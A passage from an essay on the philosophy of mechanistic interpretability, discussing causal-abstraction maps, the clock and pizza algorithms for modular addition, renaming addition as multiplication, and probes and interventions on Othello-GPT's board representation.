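Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's consequence. On their view, a causal explanation describes how we could control something and what would happen if things were different. An alignment map provides this, since we can use it to set one of the algorithm's variables while leaving the others alone. They therefore keep their definition of implementation and say that a network can implement an algorithm even if the algorithm explains little about the network. Their position is consistent, but interpretability researchers no longer learn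 what they want to know from the fact that a network implements an algorithm, because most of the control comes from the map, which already contains the algorithm's answers.

### What happened when researchers searched for the maps

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps with distributed alignment search, and compared three classes. *Identity maps* leave the units as they are, so the search only picks a set of units for each variable. *Linear maps* are essentially rotations. For *non-linear maps*, they trained a second, reversible neural network, so they could always convert the new coordinates back to the old ones.

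In their first task, a network compared two pairs of objects, with each object represented by a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of sixteen units and got more than 99 per cent of answers right. They tested three algorithms: the comparison circuit, a simpler one that has a variable only for the first pair, and one that copies the first object.

The second task uses sentences such as "Anna and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second, and it outputs the other name. The networks were four language models from the Pythia family, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the two larger ones learned the task. Pythia's makers have published copies from different stages of training, so Sutter and colleagues could also test models whose weights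 were still random.

| Task | Network | Map | Interchange intervention accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, comparison circuit | Trained | Identity | Generally the lowest |
| Pairs, comparison circuit | Trained | Linear | Much lower in the third layer than before it |
| Pairs, comparison circuit | Trained | Non-linear | Nearly perfect in all three layers |
| Pairs, comparison circuit | Random weights | Most complex non-linear | Over 80% |
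| Pairs, copy of the first object | Trained | All three | About 50% |
| Names | Random weights, all four sizes | Non-linear | 100% |
| Names | Trained, 410 million weights | Linear | Close to perfect |

The results for random weights are surprising because these networks can't do the tasks, so they don't even meet the theorem's fifth assumption. The results probably arise because the score counts only runs with an intervention. In such a run, the activations pass through the map, change, and pass back, so the map can supply whatever the network lacks.

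The algorithm that copies the first object is an exception. Sutter and colleagues found no two inputs with the same activations among 1,280,000 samples, so the activations seem to contain the information the algorithm needs. With only 1,000 examples, a non-linear map could reach over 99 per cent on the examples it had trained on. With the full 1,280,000, it never got above 55 per cent even on those. A map that must exist can therefore still be too complicated to find, in this case because it would have had to memorise too much.

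### More than one algorithm

Several algorithms can fit a network for reasons other than contrived maps. Sutter and colleagues report that Maxime Méloux and others showed in 2025 that more than one algorithm can match the same network, and that a single algorithm can match several parts of it.

Even a very small Boolean network has more than one interpretation. Suppose a network computes exclusive or with two hidden units. One unit is on if at least one input is 1, and the other is on if both are. The output is 1 if the first unit is on and the second is off. If "on" counts as 1 for both units, they compute OR and AND. If "off" counts as 1 for the second unit only, they compute OR and NAND, and the output is the AND of the two. (NAND returns 0 only when both inputs are 1.) Relabelling the first unit, with or without the second, gives two more versions. This makes four circuits with different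 gates, and *n* such units would give 2^*n*.

A mechanist can say, as Piccinini does about relabelling, that these are four notations for one computation. This is harder to say when one algorithm fits two different parts of a network. Someone who wants to change the network's behaviour has to know which part to change, and she can't tell from two successful matches whether the network uses both.

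Other cases of multiple algorithms are harmless. The comparison circuit and the algorithm with a variable only for the first pair both match the trained network under a linear map, at least before the third layer. The second algorithm just leaves out a variable that the first includes. We need a way to choose between algorithms that conflict, such as the comparison circuit and the shortcut circuit.

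### Linear maps

Most interpretability researchers allow only linear maps. This is somewhat justified, because every unit begins by taking a weighted sum of the activations before it, so the next layer can probably pick out anything a linear map can. The restriction rules out both the lookup table in the proof and our translation of the shortcut circuit, since no weighted sum of D1 and D2 is 1 whenever they are equal and 0 whenever they differ.

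Linear maps also gave more informative results in the experiments. The rules "*p* and *q*, or *q* and *r*" and "*q*, and either *p* or *r*" always give the same answer, so we can't tell from a network's answers which one it uses. Sutter and colleagues trained a network on a task of this form. With linear maps, the algorithm based on the second rule scored higher, particularly in the later layers, where the other's score fell towards 50 per cent.

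However, some networks store information in ways that no rotation can separate. In one study, small networks learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of the activations encoded the symbol, and their size encoded its place in the sequence. Geiger and colleagues say nobody has yet found a variable stored in a non-linear way in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues think such cases exist, and mention a model that places the days of the week around a circle. Geiger and colleagues count the same finding as linear, but spread over more than one dimension. So researchers who agree about the activations can still disagree about whether they fit the restriction.

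If we assume that networks store information linearly, we also can't use the resulting matches to show that they do. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy in the names task, which suggests that they had learned part of the task themselves.

### Simplicity

One might instead allow every map but prefer simple ones. In the names task, a complicated non-linear map succeeded at every stage of the largest model's training. Simpler non-linear maps reached perfect scores only later in training, and linear maps came close to perfect only at the end. It seems natural to conclude that the algorithm became easier to find because the model had come to use it.

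Sutter and colleagues find this tempting but say they can't justify it formally. They don't know how much accuracy we should give up for a simpler map. Researchers faced the same problem with *probes*, small classifiers trained to read a variable off a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn the variable for itself. Researchers suggested measuring how much a probe could memorise, or how long a description it needed, but never agreed on a solution.

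Such comparisons are informative even without an exact exchange rate. We can't learn anything about what the network learned from a high score if the same class of map does equally well on random weights. If the map does much better on the trained network, training must have made a difference. Comparing the two is a good way to reject a bad claim, but it won't always distinguish between two algorithms that both pass.

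The algorithm can also be simple, which raises the problem of the broken adder again. Suppose a network behaves exactly like the comparison circuit except that it gives the wrong answer for one input. Strictly speaking, it implements a different algorithm, one with an exception for that input. Geiger and colleagues think it may be more explanatory to say that the network uses the comparison circuit and makes a mistake. They suggest this could be because the comparison circuit is simpler, or because a larger system might treat the answer as an error and correct it. The second reason is close to Piccinini's view that a system's function determines what it should compute. Simplicity alone seems less convincing, because a network doesn't make a mistake just by departing from a simpler algorithm.

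### Predicting answers to new inputs

Geiger and colleagues put most weight on prediction. We almost never want to explain only the behaviour we have already seen. Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she uses the comparison circuit and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should be able to compare shapes with arrows without further practice. If she fails, we should doubt that she had a general way of checking for sameness.

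They cite research in which this worked for language models. The researchers located variables inside a model using only linear maps, and used those variables to predict when it would answer correctly on altered versions of a task. For example, a model that could tell whether a price lay between two numbers might have to do the same for prices in Turkish lira. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they fitted the new input to an algorithm they already used.

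Sutter and colleagues ran a similar test on the names task. In their main experiment, the test sentences were new, but the names in them had also appeared in the sentences used to train the map. When they tested on names that had not appeared in training, they could no longer find a map that worked for the model with random weights. For the trained model, non-linear maps still scored perfectly and linear maps scored fairly well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the two models, even with the powerful maps that had made them look alike.

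But testing on new inputs does not always reveal a bad match. In the task with pairs, the objects were random lists of numbers, so almost all the objects in the test must have been absent from the map's training data. A non-linear map still reached over 80 per cent on a network with random weights, presumably because it had learned a general way to compare lists of numbers. A map that can solve the task by itself will do well on new inputs whether or not the network can solve it.

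We should therefore also check the network without intervening on it. The comparison circuit predicts that a network will output whether two pairs agree, which a network with random weights doesn't do. We have good reason to think an algorithm explains a network if it predicts the network's unaided answers to new inputs, and if a map found on old inputs still gives the right results when we intervene on new ones. We need both tests because the shortcut circuit gives the same answers as the comparison circuit for every input of 0s and 1s. We could only tell the two circuits apart by what happens inside them, or by giving them new kinds of objects and seeing which parts have to change.

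### Fixing the content first

A defender of the semantic view could say that we should expect activations alone not to determine which algorithm a network implements. Geiger and colleagues mention that one could first establish, on independent grounds, what the network's states represent, and then allow only maps consistent with those representations.

If we swapped 0 and 1 for B1, B2 and C, the comparison circuit would consist of three exclusive-or gates, and an output of 1 would mean that the pairs do not agree. If we know what the inputs and outputs stand for, we know which output means agreement, and so how to label C. But this doesn't help us choose between the comparison circuit and the shortcut circuit, because they have the same inputs and outputs, as do all the algorithms that the theorem matches to a network.

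We would have to know what the hidden states represent. Carrying information about something isn't enough to represent it, because if the theorem's second assumption holds, every layer carries complete information about the input, including whether the first pair matches, whether the second does, and what the first object was. And if the content of a hidden state depends on its role in the algorithm, which is largely how Geiger and colleagues think of it, we can't use the content to identify the algorithm without a version of the circularity that Dewhurst warned about.

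The philosopher Nicholas Shea suggests attributing representations to a network only if they play an important part in how it deals with new inputs. This would avoid the circle, because we can observe how a network deals with new inputs before we decide what its states represent. But a mechanist can use the same observations to choose the algorithm directly. She can group two activation patterns because later layers respond to them in the same way and still do so for new objects, just as we grouped the states of h1 and h2 by what the next layer receives.

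Content may still matter to which new inputs we try. We include prices in lira in the test because they are prices, which we know from what the symbols stand for. A mechanist can reply that content guides our choice of inputs, but that the network's outputs do not depend on why we chose them. That seems right for any one test, but it is less clear that the mechanist can say which algorithm the network uses *for comparing prices* without relying on what counts as a price.

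## A network trained on modular addition

A mechanist should find it easier to leave content out when a network's symbols have no use outside its training task. The best-known networks of this kind perform *modular addition*, in which counting restarts at 0 when it reaches a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, the sum of 100 and 20 is 7.

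Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It receives two tokens and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. Each token enters as a list of 113 digits, with a 1 in that token's place and 0s everywhere else, so the token for 5 is no more like the token for 6 than the one for 90. The network then replaces each token with its *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers that are random before training, so it can learn how the tokens are related only from the training examples.

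The training examples covered 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of these right but failed on the rest, as if it had memorised the examples. After about 10,000 passes through them, its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. It happened only with a penalty on large weights or some similar constraint.

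### Adding by rotation

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights to find out what the network had learned. On their account, it adds in four steps:

1. Place each token on a circle. Token *a* gets the coordinates cos *wa* and sin *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*, the number of times we go round the circle in counting from 0 to 113.
2. Combine the two points into a third whose angle is the sum of their angles, using the rule cos(*wa* + *wb*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb* and the matching rule for sines.
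3. For each possible answer *c*, compute cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). This is 1 if *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise.
4. Do this at several frequencies and add up the results.

On a clock face, 10 lies at 300 degrees and 3 at 90 degrees. The cosine of the combined angle is 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87, and its sine is 0.5, which puts it at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The fourth step matters because a single circle separates the answers poorly. At any one frequency, the best wrong answer modulo 113 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. Different wrong answers come close at different frequencies, so adding the scores makes the right one stand out.

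The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A sum of five cosines of the kind in step 3 accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the network did much worse. When they removed everything except the five, its error fell by 70 per cent. The effects of these removals are hard to explain unless the network relied on the five frequencies, whereas a pattern could fit the scores well even if the network did not depend on it.

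### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this method the *clock* and reported that similar networks often use a different one. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. One had ordinary *attention*, which multiplies each token's embedding by a weight that depends on the tokens, so it can supply the products that step 2 of the clock requires. The other had constant attention weights, so its attention layer could only add embeddings.

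The networks with constant attention learned what Zhong and colleagues call the *pizza*:

1. Place both tokens on a circle, as the clock does.
2. Find the midpoint between the two points.
3. Work out which line through the centre of the circle the midpoint lies on, and give the highest score to the answer that belongs to that line.

On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 3, 0 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4. The midpoints of the first two pairs lie in the direction of 2 o'clock, and the midpoint of the third lies in the opposite direction, towards 8 o'clock, so all three are on the same line. The network can get from the line to the answer using only absolute values, which its ReLU units can easily compute, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*.

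The method fails for tokens on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint is the centre for both 5 and 11 and 4 and 10, but the first pair adds up to 4 and the second to 2. More generally, the pizza's score for an answer is the clock's score multiplied by |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)|, which shrinks as the tokens get further apart. Networks compensate by using several circles, since tokens that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another.

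Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the algorithms apart. *Gradient symmetricity* measures whether a small change to the first embedding affects the scores in the same way as a small change to the second. It should in the pizza, where only the midpoint matters, but generally not in the clock. *Distance irrelevance* is low if the score of the right answer depends mainly on how far apart the tokens are. The two networks they studied most closely gave these results:

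| Measurement | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 91.4% | 100% |

When the researchers restricted the first network to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75 per cent. They trained other networks with attention set between the two extremes, and found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock as attention increased. Some networks seemed to use both. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the tokens in circles by the researchers' strict standard, and the researchers left the others for later study.

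### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one template. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number by its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the template, each unit responds to answers that lie close together on the circle for its frequency, and the network picks the answer with the most support from units across all frequencies. The template implies that a network needs only a few frequencies, and that this number is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in all three kinds of network.

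They still accept that clocks and pizzas are very different circuits. They compare the two to versions of a program that explores a network of roads by visiting all the nearest places first. The versions follow the same algorithm even if they store their lists of places in different data structures.

Later that year, several of the same researchers made a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that trained networks do not naturally learn the clock. They start from the finding that the input to a unit in the first hidden layer is close to

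cos(*wa* + *s*) + cos(*wb* + *t*),

where *s* and *t* are fixed shifts for that unit. If *s* equals *t* in every unit with a given frequency, these inputs depend only on the midpoint of the two tokens, as in the pizza. If the shifts are unrelated, the inputs keep the positions of both tokens, which together form a *torus*, the surface of a ring doughnut. Neither case gives the clock, whose combined point lies on the circle itself.

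They then examined more than 700 trained networks. Networks with ordinary attention and networks with constant attention had almost the same distribution of shifts, with *s* usually close to *t*. They also found the pizza's disc of midpoints in a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a clock. In that network, two dimensions captured over 99 per cent of the variation at one frequency. Networks that received the two embeddings side by side, instead of added together, formed a torus. Because flattening the torus gives the disc, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count all of these as one family.

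This is good evidence that the first hidden layers are alike, but it is less clear that the same is true of the whole algorithms. A network that only averaged its embeddings would have symmetric gradients, yet the supposed clock had a gradient symmetricity of 33 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for the other network. Anyone who says that the supposed clock is really a pizza has to explain this difference.

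Whether two networks run the same algorithm also depends on how much detail we include. If we leave each network only one circle, the pizza description predicts errors in sums of tokens that lie nearly opposite each other. The template does not predict these errors, so we need the finer description to explain them. But the template explains why so few frequencies are enough for a large modulus, and the difference between clocks and pizzas doesn't matter for that question. In the terms of causal abstraction, both networks could match the same coarse algorithm while only one matches a given finer one.

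But the description can be too coarse. "Return the right sum" fits every successful network, including one that has memorised all 12,769 answers. The template is more informative because it rules out memorisation and its prediction about frequencies could have turned out false.

### Addition becomes multiplication

So far we have taken it for granted that these networks add. Consider a smaller network that adds modulo 4:

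| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Now rename the tokens. Let 0 become 1, let 1 become 2, let 2 become 4, and leave 3 as it is:

| × | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| **2** | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **4** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

This is multiplication modulo 5. For example, 2 × 4 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. As with the repainted adding machine, the renaming works for every pair because each new name is 2 to the power of the old one, here modulo 5.

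The network that Nanda and colleagues studied also multiplies under a suitable renaming. If we replace each token *x* with the remainder of 4^*x* on division by 227, its addition table becomes a multiplication table modulo 227, restricted to 113 of the numbers from 1 to 226. The exponents repeat every 113, as addition modulo 113 requires, because 4^113 leaves a remainder of 1.

Nothing inside the network favours either set of names. The lists of digits that stand for the tokens have no order, and the first embeddings are random, so training on the renamed table could have produced exactly the same weights. The circles don't show that the tokens are consecutive whole numbers either. On the circle for frequency 14, the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105.

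*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts the network's rotations with a slide rule. But sums become products in both cases if we put the right numerals on the rule or around the network's circles.

Renaming tokens doesn't let us describe the network as computing any operation we like. Addition modulo 4 and multiplication modulo 8 on the numbers 1, 3, 5 and 7 both have tables with four rows, but no renaming turns one table into the other. Every number in the multiplication table gives 1 when multiplied by itself, while adding a number to itself modulo 4 sometimes gives 0 and sometimes 2. Including zero in a multiplication table can also prevent it from being renamed as an addition table. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) reports training networks to multiply all the numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. Without zero, the table could be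 renamed to match addition modulo 112. But zero times anything is zero, and no token in an addition table behaves like that.

### What each view says about the two tables

A mechanist who individuates computations by structure would say that the small network performs one computation, which both tables describe, and that "addition" and "multiplication" are two names for it, much as Dewhurst treats "AND" and "OR". Coelho Mollo's version seems to fit best because he individuates by pattern. Dewhurst individuates by physical details, so on his version two networks trained from different random starting weights would probably count as performing different computations even if both used the pizza algorithm.

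A mechanist who appeals to function could agree, and Piccinini probably would, since he regards relabelling as something an observer does. Training gives no reason to prefer addition, because it adjusted the weights to produce the right token for each pair of tokens and would have made the same adjustments under the other names. Training by itself may not even give the network the function of following the whole table, because 70 per cent of the pairs were not among the examples. To call a wrong answer on one of those pairs a miscomputation, we may have to appeal to what the researchers wanted.

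But function can distinguish addition from multiplication if the network is connected to something else. Suppose a machine converts inserted coins to tokens for the network and pays out coins according to the network's answer. If we insert 1 coin and then 2, it pays out 3. A second machine contains a copy of the network but is wired differently, and it pays out 3 coins for 2 and then 4. The first machine adds modulo 4, and the second multiplies modulo 5. A mechanist can say this without mentioning what any token stands for, because the number of coins doesn't depend on what we call them.

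Defenders of the semantic view would disagree among themselves. On Rescorla's view of computers that add, the researchers who wrote the training examples made the network an adder by using its tokens to stand for numbers. By his main argument, Shagrir should say that the computation is the same whether the tokens are read as sums or as products, because renaming them leaves every grouping of physical states unchanged. The sums and products also have the same mathematical form, so the network could serve as a model of either. This conclusion fits what he says about the calculator and the fruit, but it fits less well with his claim that one gate computes OR in one robot arm and AND in another.

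### Which findings survive new names

Some published findings depend on the names of the tokens. Earlier researchers found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, which suggested that these networks use a different and messier method than networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that the mess comes from the analysis, which arranged the tokens in the order that suits addition. When the tokens are put in the order that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies remain and the units fall into clear groups.

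The paper concludes that the network reduces multiplication to addition through the *discrete logarithm*, which is the exponent we used in the small example. (Modulo 5 with base 2, the discrete logarithm of 4 is 2.) The description is accurate, but it may suggest that the network first converts numbers into exponents, an extra step that an adding network doesn't need. Both networks look up where each token belongs on a circle. We could equally say that the adding network reduces addition to multiplication.

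Even an adding network can be described as adding under more than one set of names for its tokens. If we rename each token *a* as 2*a* modulo 113, sums remain correct because 2*a* + 2*b* is 2(*a* + *b*), but the network's frequencies change from 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 to 7, 39, 36, 21 and 26. McCracken and colleagues use such renamings to compare units with different frequencies by giving them the same form.

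| Finding | Does it survive renaming? |
|---|---|
| The network places tokens on circles and combines their angles | Yes |
| It relies on five frequencies | Yes, if we rename the tokens in the analysis too |
| Those frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | No |
| Gradient symmetricity is 99% in one network and 33% in another | Yes |
| Distance irrelevance is 0.17 in one network and 0.85 in another | Yes, with ratios in place of differences if we read the network as multiplying |
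| Networks need many more frequencies to multiply than to add | No |
| The network adds | Only if something outside it determines the names |

Interpretability researchers lose little by giving up the claim that the network computes addition rather than multiplication. Their remaining findings are about the activations and how they depend on the input tokens, and so is the whole dispute over whether networks use the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm.

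### Testing two interpretations for equivalence

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test for whether two networks share an algorithm that doesn't require anyone to describe the algorithm first. Their principle is that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, at least approximately. The test works as follows:

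1. Make a variant of each network by changing parts that don't affect how it does the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn the first network's activations into those of its own variant, and the reverse. Do the same for the first network and the second network.
3. Record whether the first network is closer to its own variant. Then repeat the comparison starting from the second network.
4. Repeat with new variants. The score, *congruity*, is 1 if each network is closer to its own variant half the time, and 0 if it always is.

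A score near 1 means that we cannot tell the second network apart from another variant of the first using the activations. Sun and Toneva tried the test on networks they had built by hand, so they knew which procedure each one followed. The task was to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They used six procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 variants for each. Networks with the same procedure scored high. Different sorting procedures averaged 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting procedures. The score therefore gives some idea of how different two algorithms are.

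They also tested language models on the names task. Earlier researchers had found that models in the GPT-2 family use one circuit for this task and models in the Pythia family use another. Average congruity between the families was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

The test would not settle the dispute about modular addition by itself. It requires linear maps in both directions, and a linear map can flatten the torus into the pizza's disc but cannot recover the torus from the disc. The test would therefore tend to separate, at the first hidden layer, networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues put in the same family. Sun and Toneva also acknowledge that equivalence depends on the chosen level of abstraction. If an interpretation includes every detail of a circuit, only that circuit implements it, but if it includes only inputs and outputs, every network that gives the right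 answers does.

The test also requires us to know which inputs to the two networks correspond. Suppose we take two copies of the network that Nanda and colleagues trained, and give the second copy's tokens their new names for multiplication. The copies' activations are identical if we match the tokens by powers of 4, but may look unrelated if we match tokens with the same name wherever we can. We have to decide how to match the tokens before we can run the test, so we can't use it to find out whether adding and multiplying are the same computation.

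### More than one decomposition

Choosing a level of abstraction is part of a wider choice about which parts to divide a network into. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises the assumption that each network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the only real one, and which level matters most depends on what they want to explain or control. On this view, called *explanatory pluralism*, we should judge a decomposition by how well it helps us understand, predict and change the network.

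One of their examples involves *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that researchers train to re-express activations as combinations of a few *features* from a large set. What looks like one feature under some settings may split into several under others. Williams and colleagues suggest that there may be no uniquely true set of features, whereas researchers often treat this splitting as a sign that they haven't yet found the true ones.

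Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, agree that the features are not a unique decomposition. They recommend treating the choice of parts as a hypothesis and looking for what stays the same when the details change. For example, two sparse autoencoders can have different features that cover much the same set of directions.

Modular addition supports a modest pluralism. We can divide the network into single units, groups of units that share a frequency, or the steps of the template. All three descriptions can be true because the groups are made up of units and the steps are made up of groups. Removing a frequency requires the description in terms of groups, since changing a single unit would probably do very little. But not every disagreement depends on what we want to explain. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, a network that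 researchers had classified as a clock has a disc of midpoints in its first hidden layer. Our purposes don't affect whether the disc is there or whether the network relies on it.

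## A network trained on Othello moves

When a network adds modulo 113, its input tokens already stand for the numbers it adds. The network Othello-GPT receives only a list of moves in the board game Othello, but researchers make the more surprising claim that its activations represent the board.

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, starting from four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row begins with an empty square, two white discs and a black disc, Black can play in the empty square and turn both white discs black. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that whether a move is legal therefore depends on discs all over the board, not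 just on the previous move.

### Learning from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move. Each of the 60 squares on which players can put a disc had its own token, with a random embedding, so the input did not encode that C4 is next to B4. The training data were 20 million games in which a program had chosen legal moves at random, so the network could learn the rules from them but no strategy.

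In new games, the network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second network, trained on championship games between human players, chose illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time.

To check that the network had not memorised whole games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on ordinary games was still 0.02 per cent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) takes this as strong evidence against a look-up table, because such a table would have had no entries for the missing games.

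### Decoding the board

To find out whether the network's activations contain information about the board, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. They left the network's weights unchanged and tested the probes on activations that were not in the training data.

A *linear* probe bases its answer on weighted sums of the activations. Li and colleagues found that linear probes did badly, while non-linear probes, which were themselves small neural networks, did very well. They concluded that the network represented the board non-linearly.

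Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe on the same network with different labels. (Nanda also worked on the modular addition network.) Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. The linear probe then did better than the non-linear one had. The last row of the table gives their result, and the others give those of Li and colleagues:

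| Probe | Labels | Network | Lowest error in any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Random weights | 26.7% |
| Linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Random weights | 25.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | Trained | 1.7% |
| Linear | Mover's, opponent's, empty | Trained | 0.4% |

The labels matter because a linear probe cannot get a disc's colour from its owner. A disc is black if it is the mover's and Black is to move, or if it is the opponent's and White is to move. The probe would therefore have to check whether "the disc is the mover's" and "Black is to move" are both true or both false, and no weighted sum can do that. (A linear map could not turn the shortcut circuit into the comparison circuit for the same reason.) About 53 per cent of squares are empty on average, so a probe that identified every empty square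 and guessed the colour of every disc would have an error rate of about 24 per cent. The linear probes for colour had roughly this error rate.

### Editing the board

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the non-linear probe's output showed a board with one square altered, then ran the rest of the network. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also receive information that the first edit did not change.

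They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. The network averaged 2.68 errors without an edit and 0.12 with one. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with a much simpler method. For each label, the linear probe supplies a direction in activation space. To turn an opponent's disc into the mover's, they added the "mover's" direction for that square to the activations at every layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc left an average of 0.02.

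### A board or a collection of local rules

These edits are good evidence that the network uses something like a board, but not that it always does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probe got all 64 squares right with the earliest at which the legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often towards the end. When only a few squares are empty, a cruder rule may be enough to find the legal moves. But editing the board late in the game still worked, so the network may use both methods.

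Jennifer Lin and others concluded in 2024 that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics" (described in Cao, Hindupur and Ba, *From States to Dynamics*, 2026). One neuron they found becomes active after a move that traps discs, and it switches the network's record of those discs from one player to the other. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a search for such neurons using decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions about the board.

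Local rules are compatible with a board, since a network could use many of them to keep its board up to date. The decision trees take facts about the board as input, so a neuron that follows one may be using the board state that earlier layers computed. The same paper accepts that the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict moves.

Other tests suggest that the board is incomplete or unreliable. According to Cao and colleagues, Keyon Vafa and others showed in 2024 that a network trained on championship games sometimes accepts a move after one opening but rejects it after another that leads to the same position. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on random games did not have these problems.

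Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks learn new tasks. For each task, they assigned 0 or 1 to each board at random, trained a network on a small sample of these labels, and looked at its answers for other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board. Over many such tasks, it should also tell different boards apart. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for treating identical boards alike and 0.624 for telling different boards apart. A transformer with random weights scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning Othello had not helped the network treat identical boards alike and had made it worse at telling different boards apart.

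The networks were especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal moves. In the row we started with, Black could still play in the empty square if the second white disc were black. A transformer can use the whole list of moves at every step, so it doesn't have to keep track of a disc that doesn't affect the next move. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some squares wrong but the legal moves right.

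This finding is compatible with the earlier probe results. Vafa and colleagues changed the networks' weights, and they say they are studying a way of learning, not a fixed network. Othello-GPT's activations can contain nearly the whole board even if a network that learns a new task from a few examples relies on only part of it.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they had learned very similar features of the board. These features are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network, though the networks might not use them.

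### Two senses of "feature"

Williams and colleagues note that interpretability researchers use "feature" both for part of a network, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space, and for a property of the input, such as a curve in an image. Iwan Williams had traced this confusion in 2024 to a failure to distinguish vehicles from content.

In Othello-GPT, the "mover's" direction for a square is a vehicle. If it represents that the disc there belongs to the player whose turn it is, then that is its content. Adding this direction changes the moves the network predicts. This finding is about the vehicle, and would remain true even if the direction represented nothing. The claim that the network represents whose disc it is, rather than its colour, is about content.

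The claim that the representation is linear concerns both the vehicle and what it represents. The activations are related linearly to ownership but non-linearly to colour, so Nanda and colleagues can say that their results don't contradict those of Li and colleagues. They give the example of a neuron whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects, which we could call a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of distance squared. The activations are the same either way, so we can't say whether a vehicle is linear until we say what it is supposed to represent.

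### Information, use and misrepresentation

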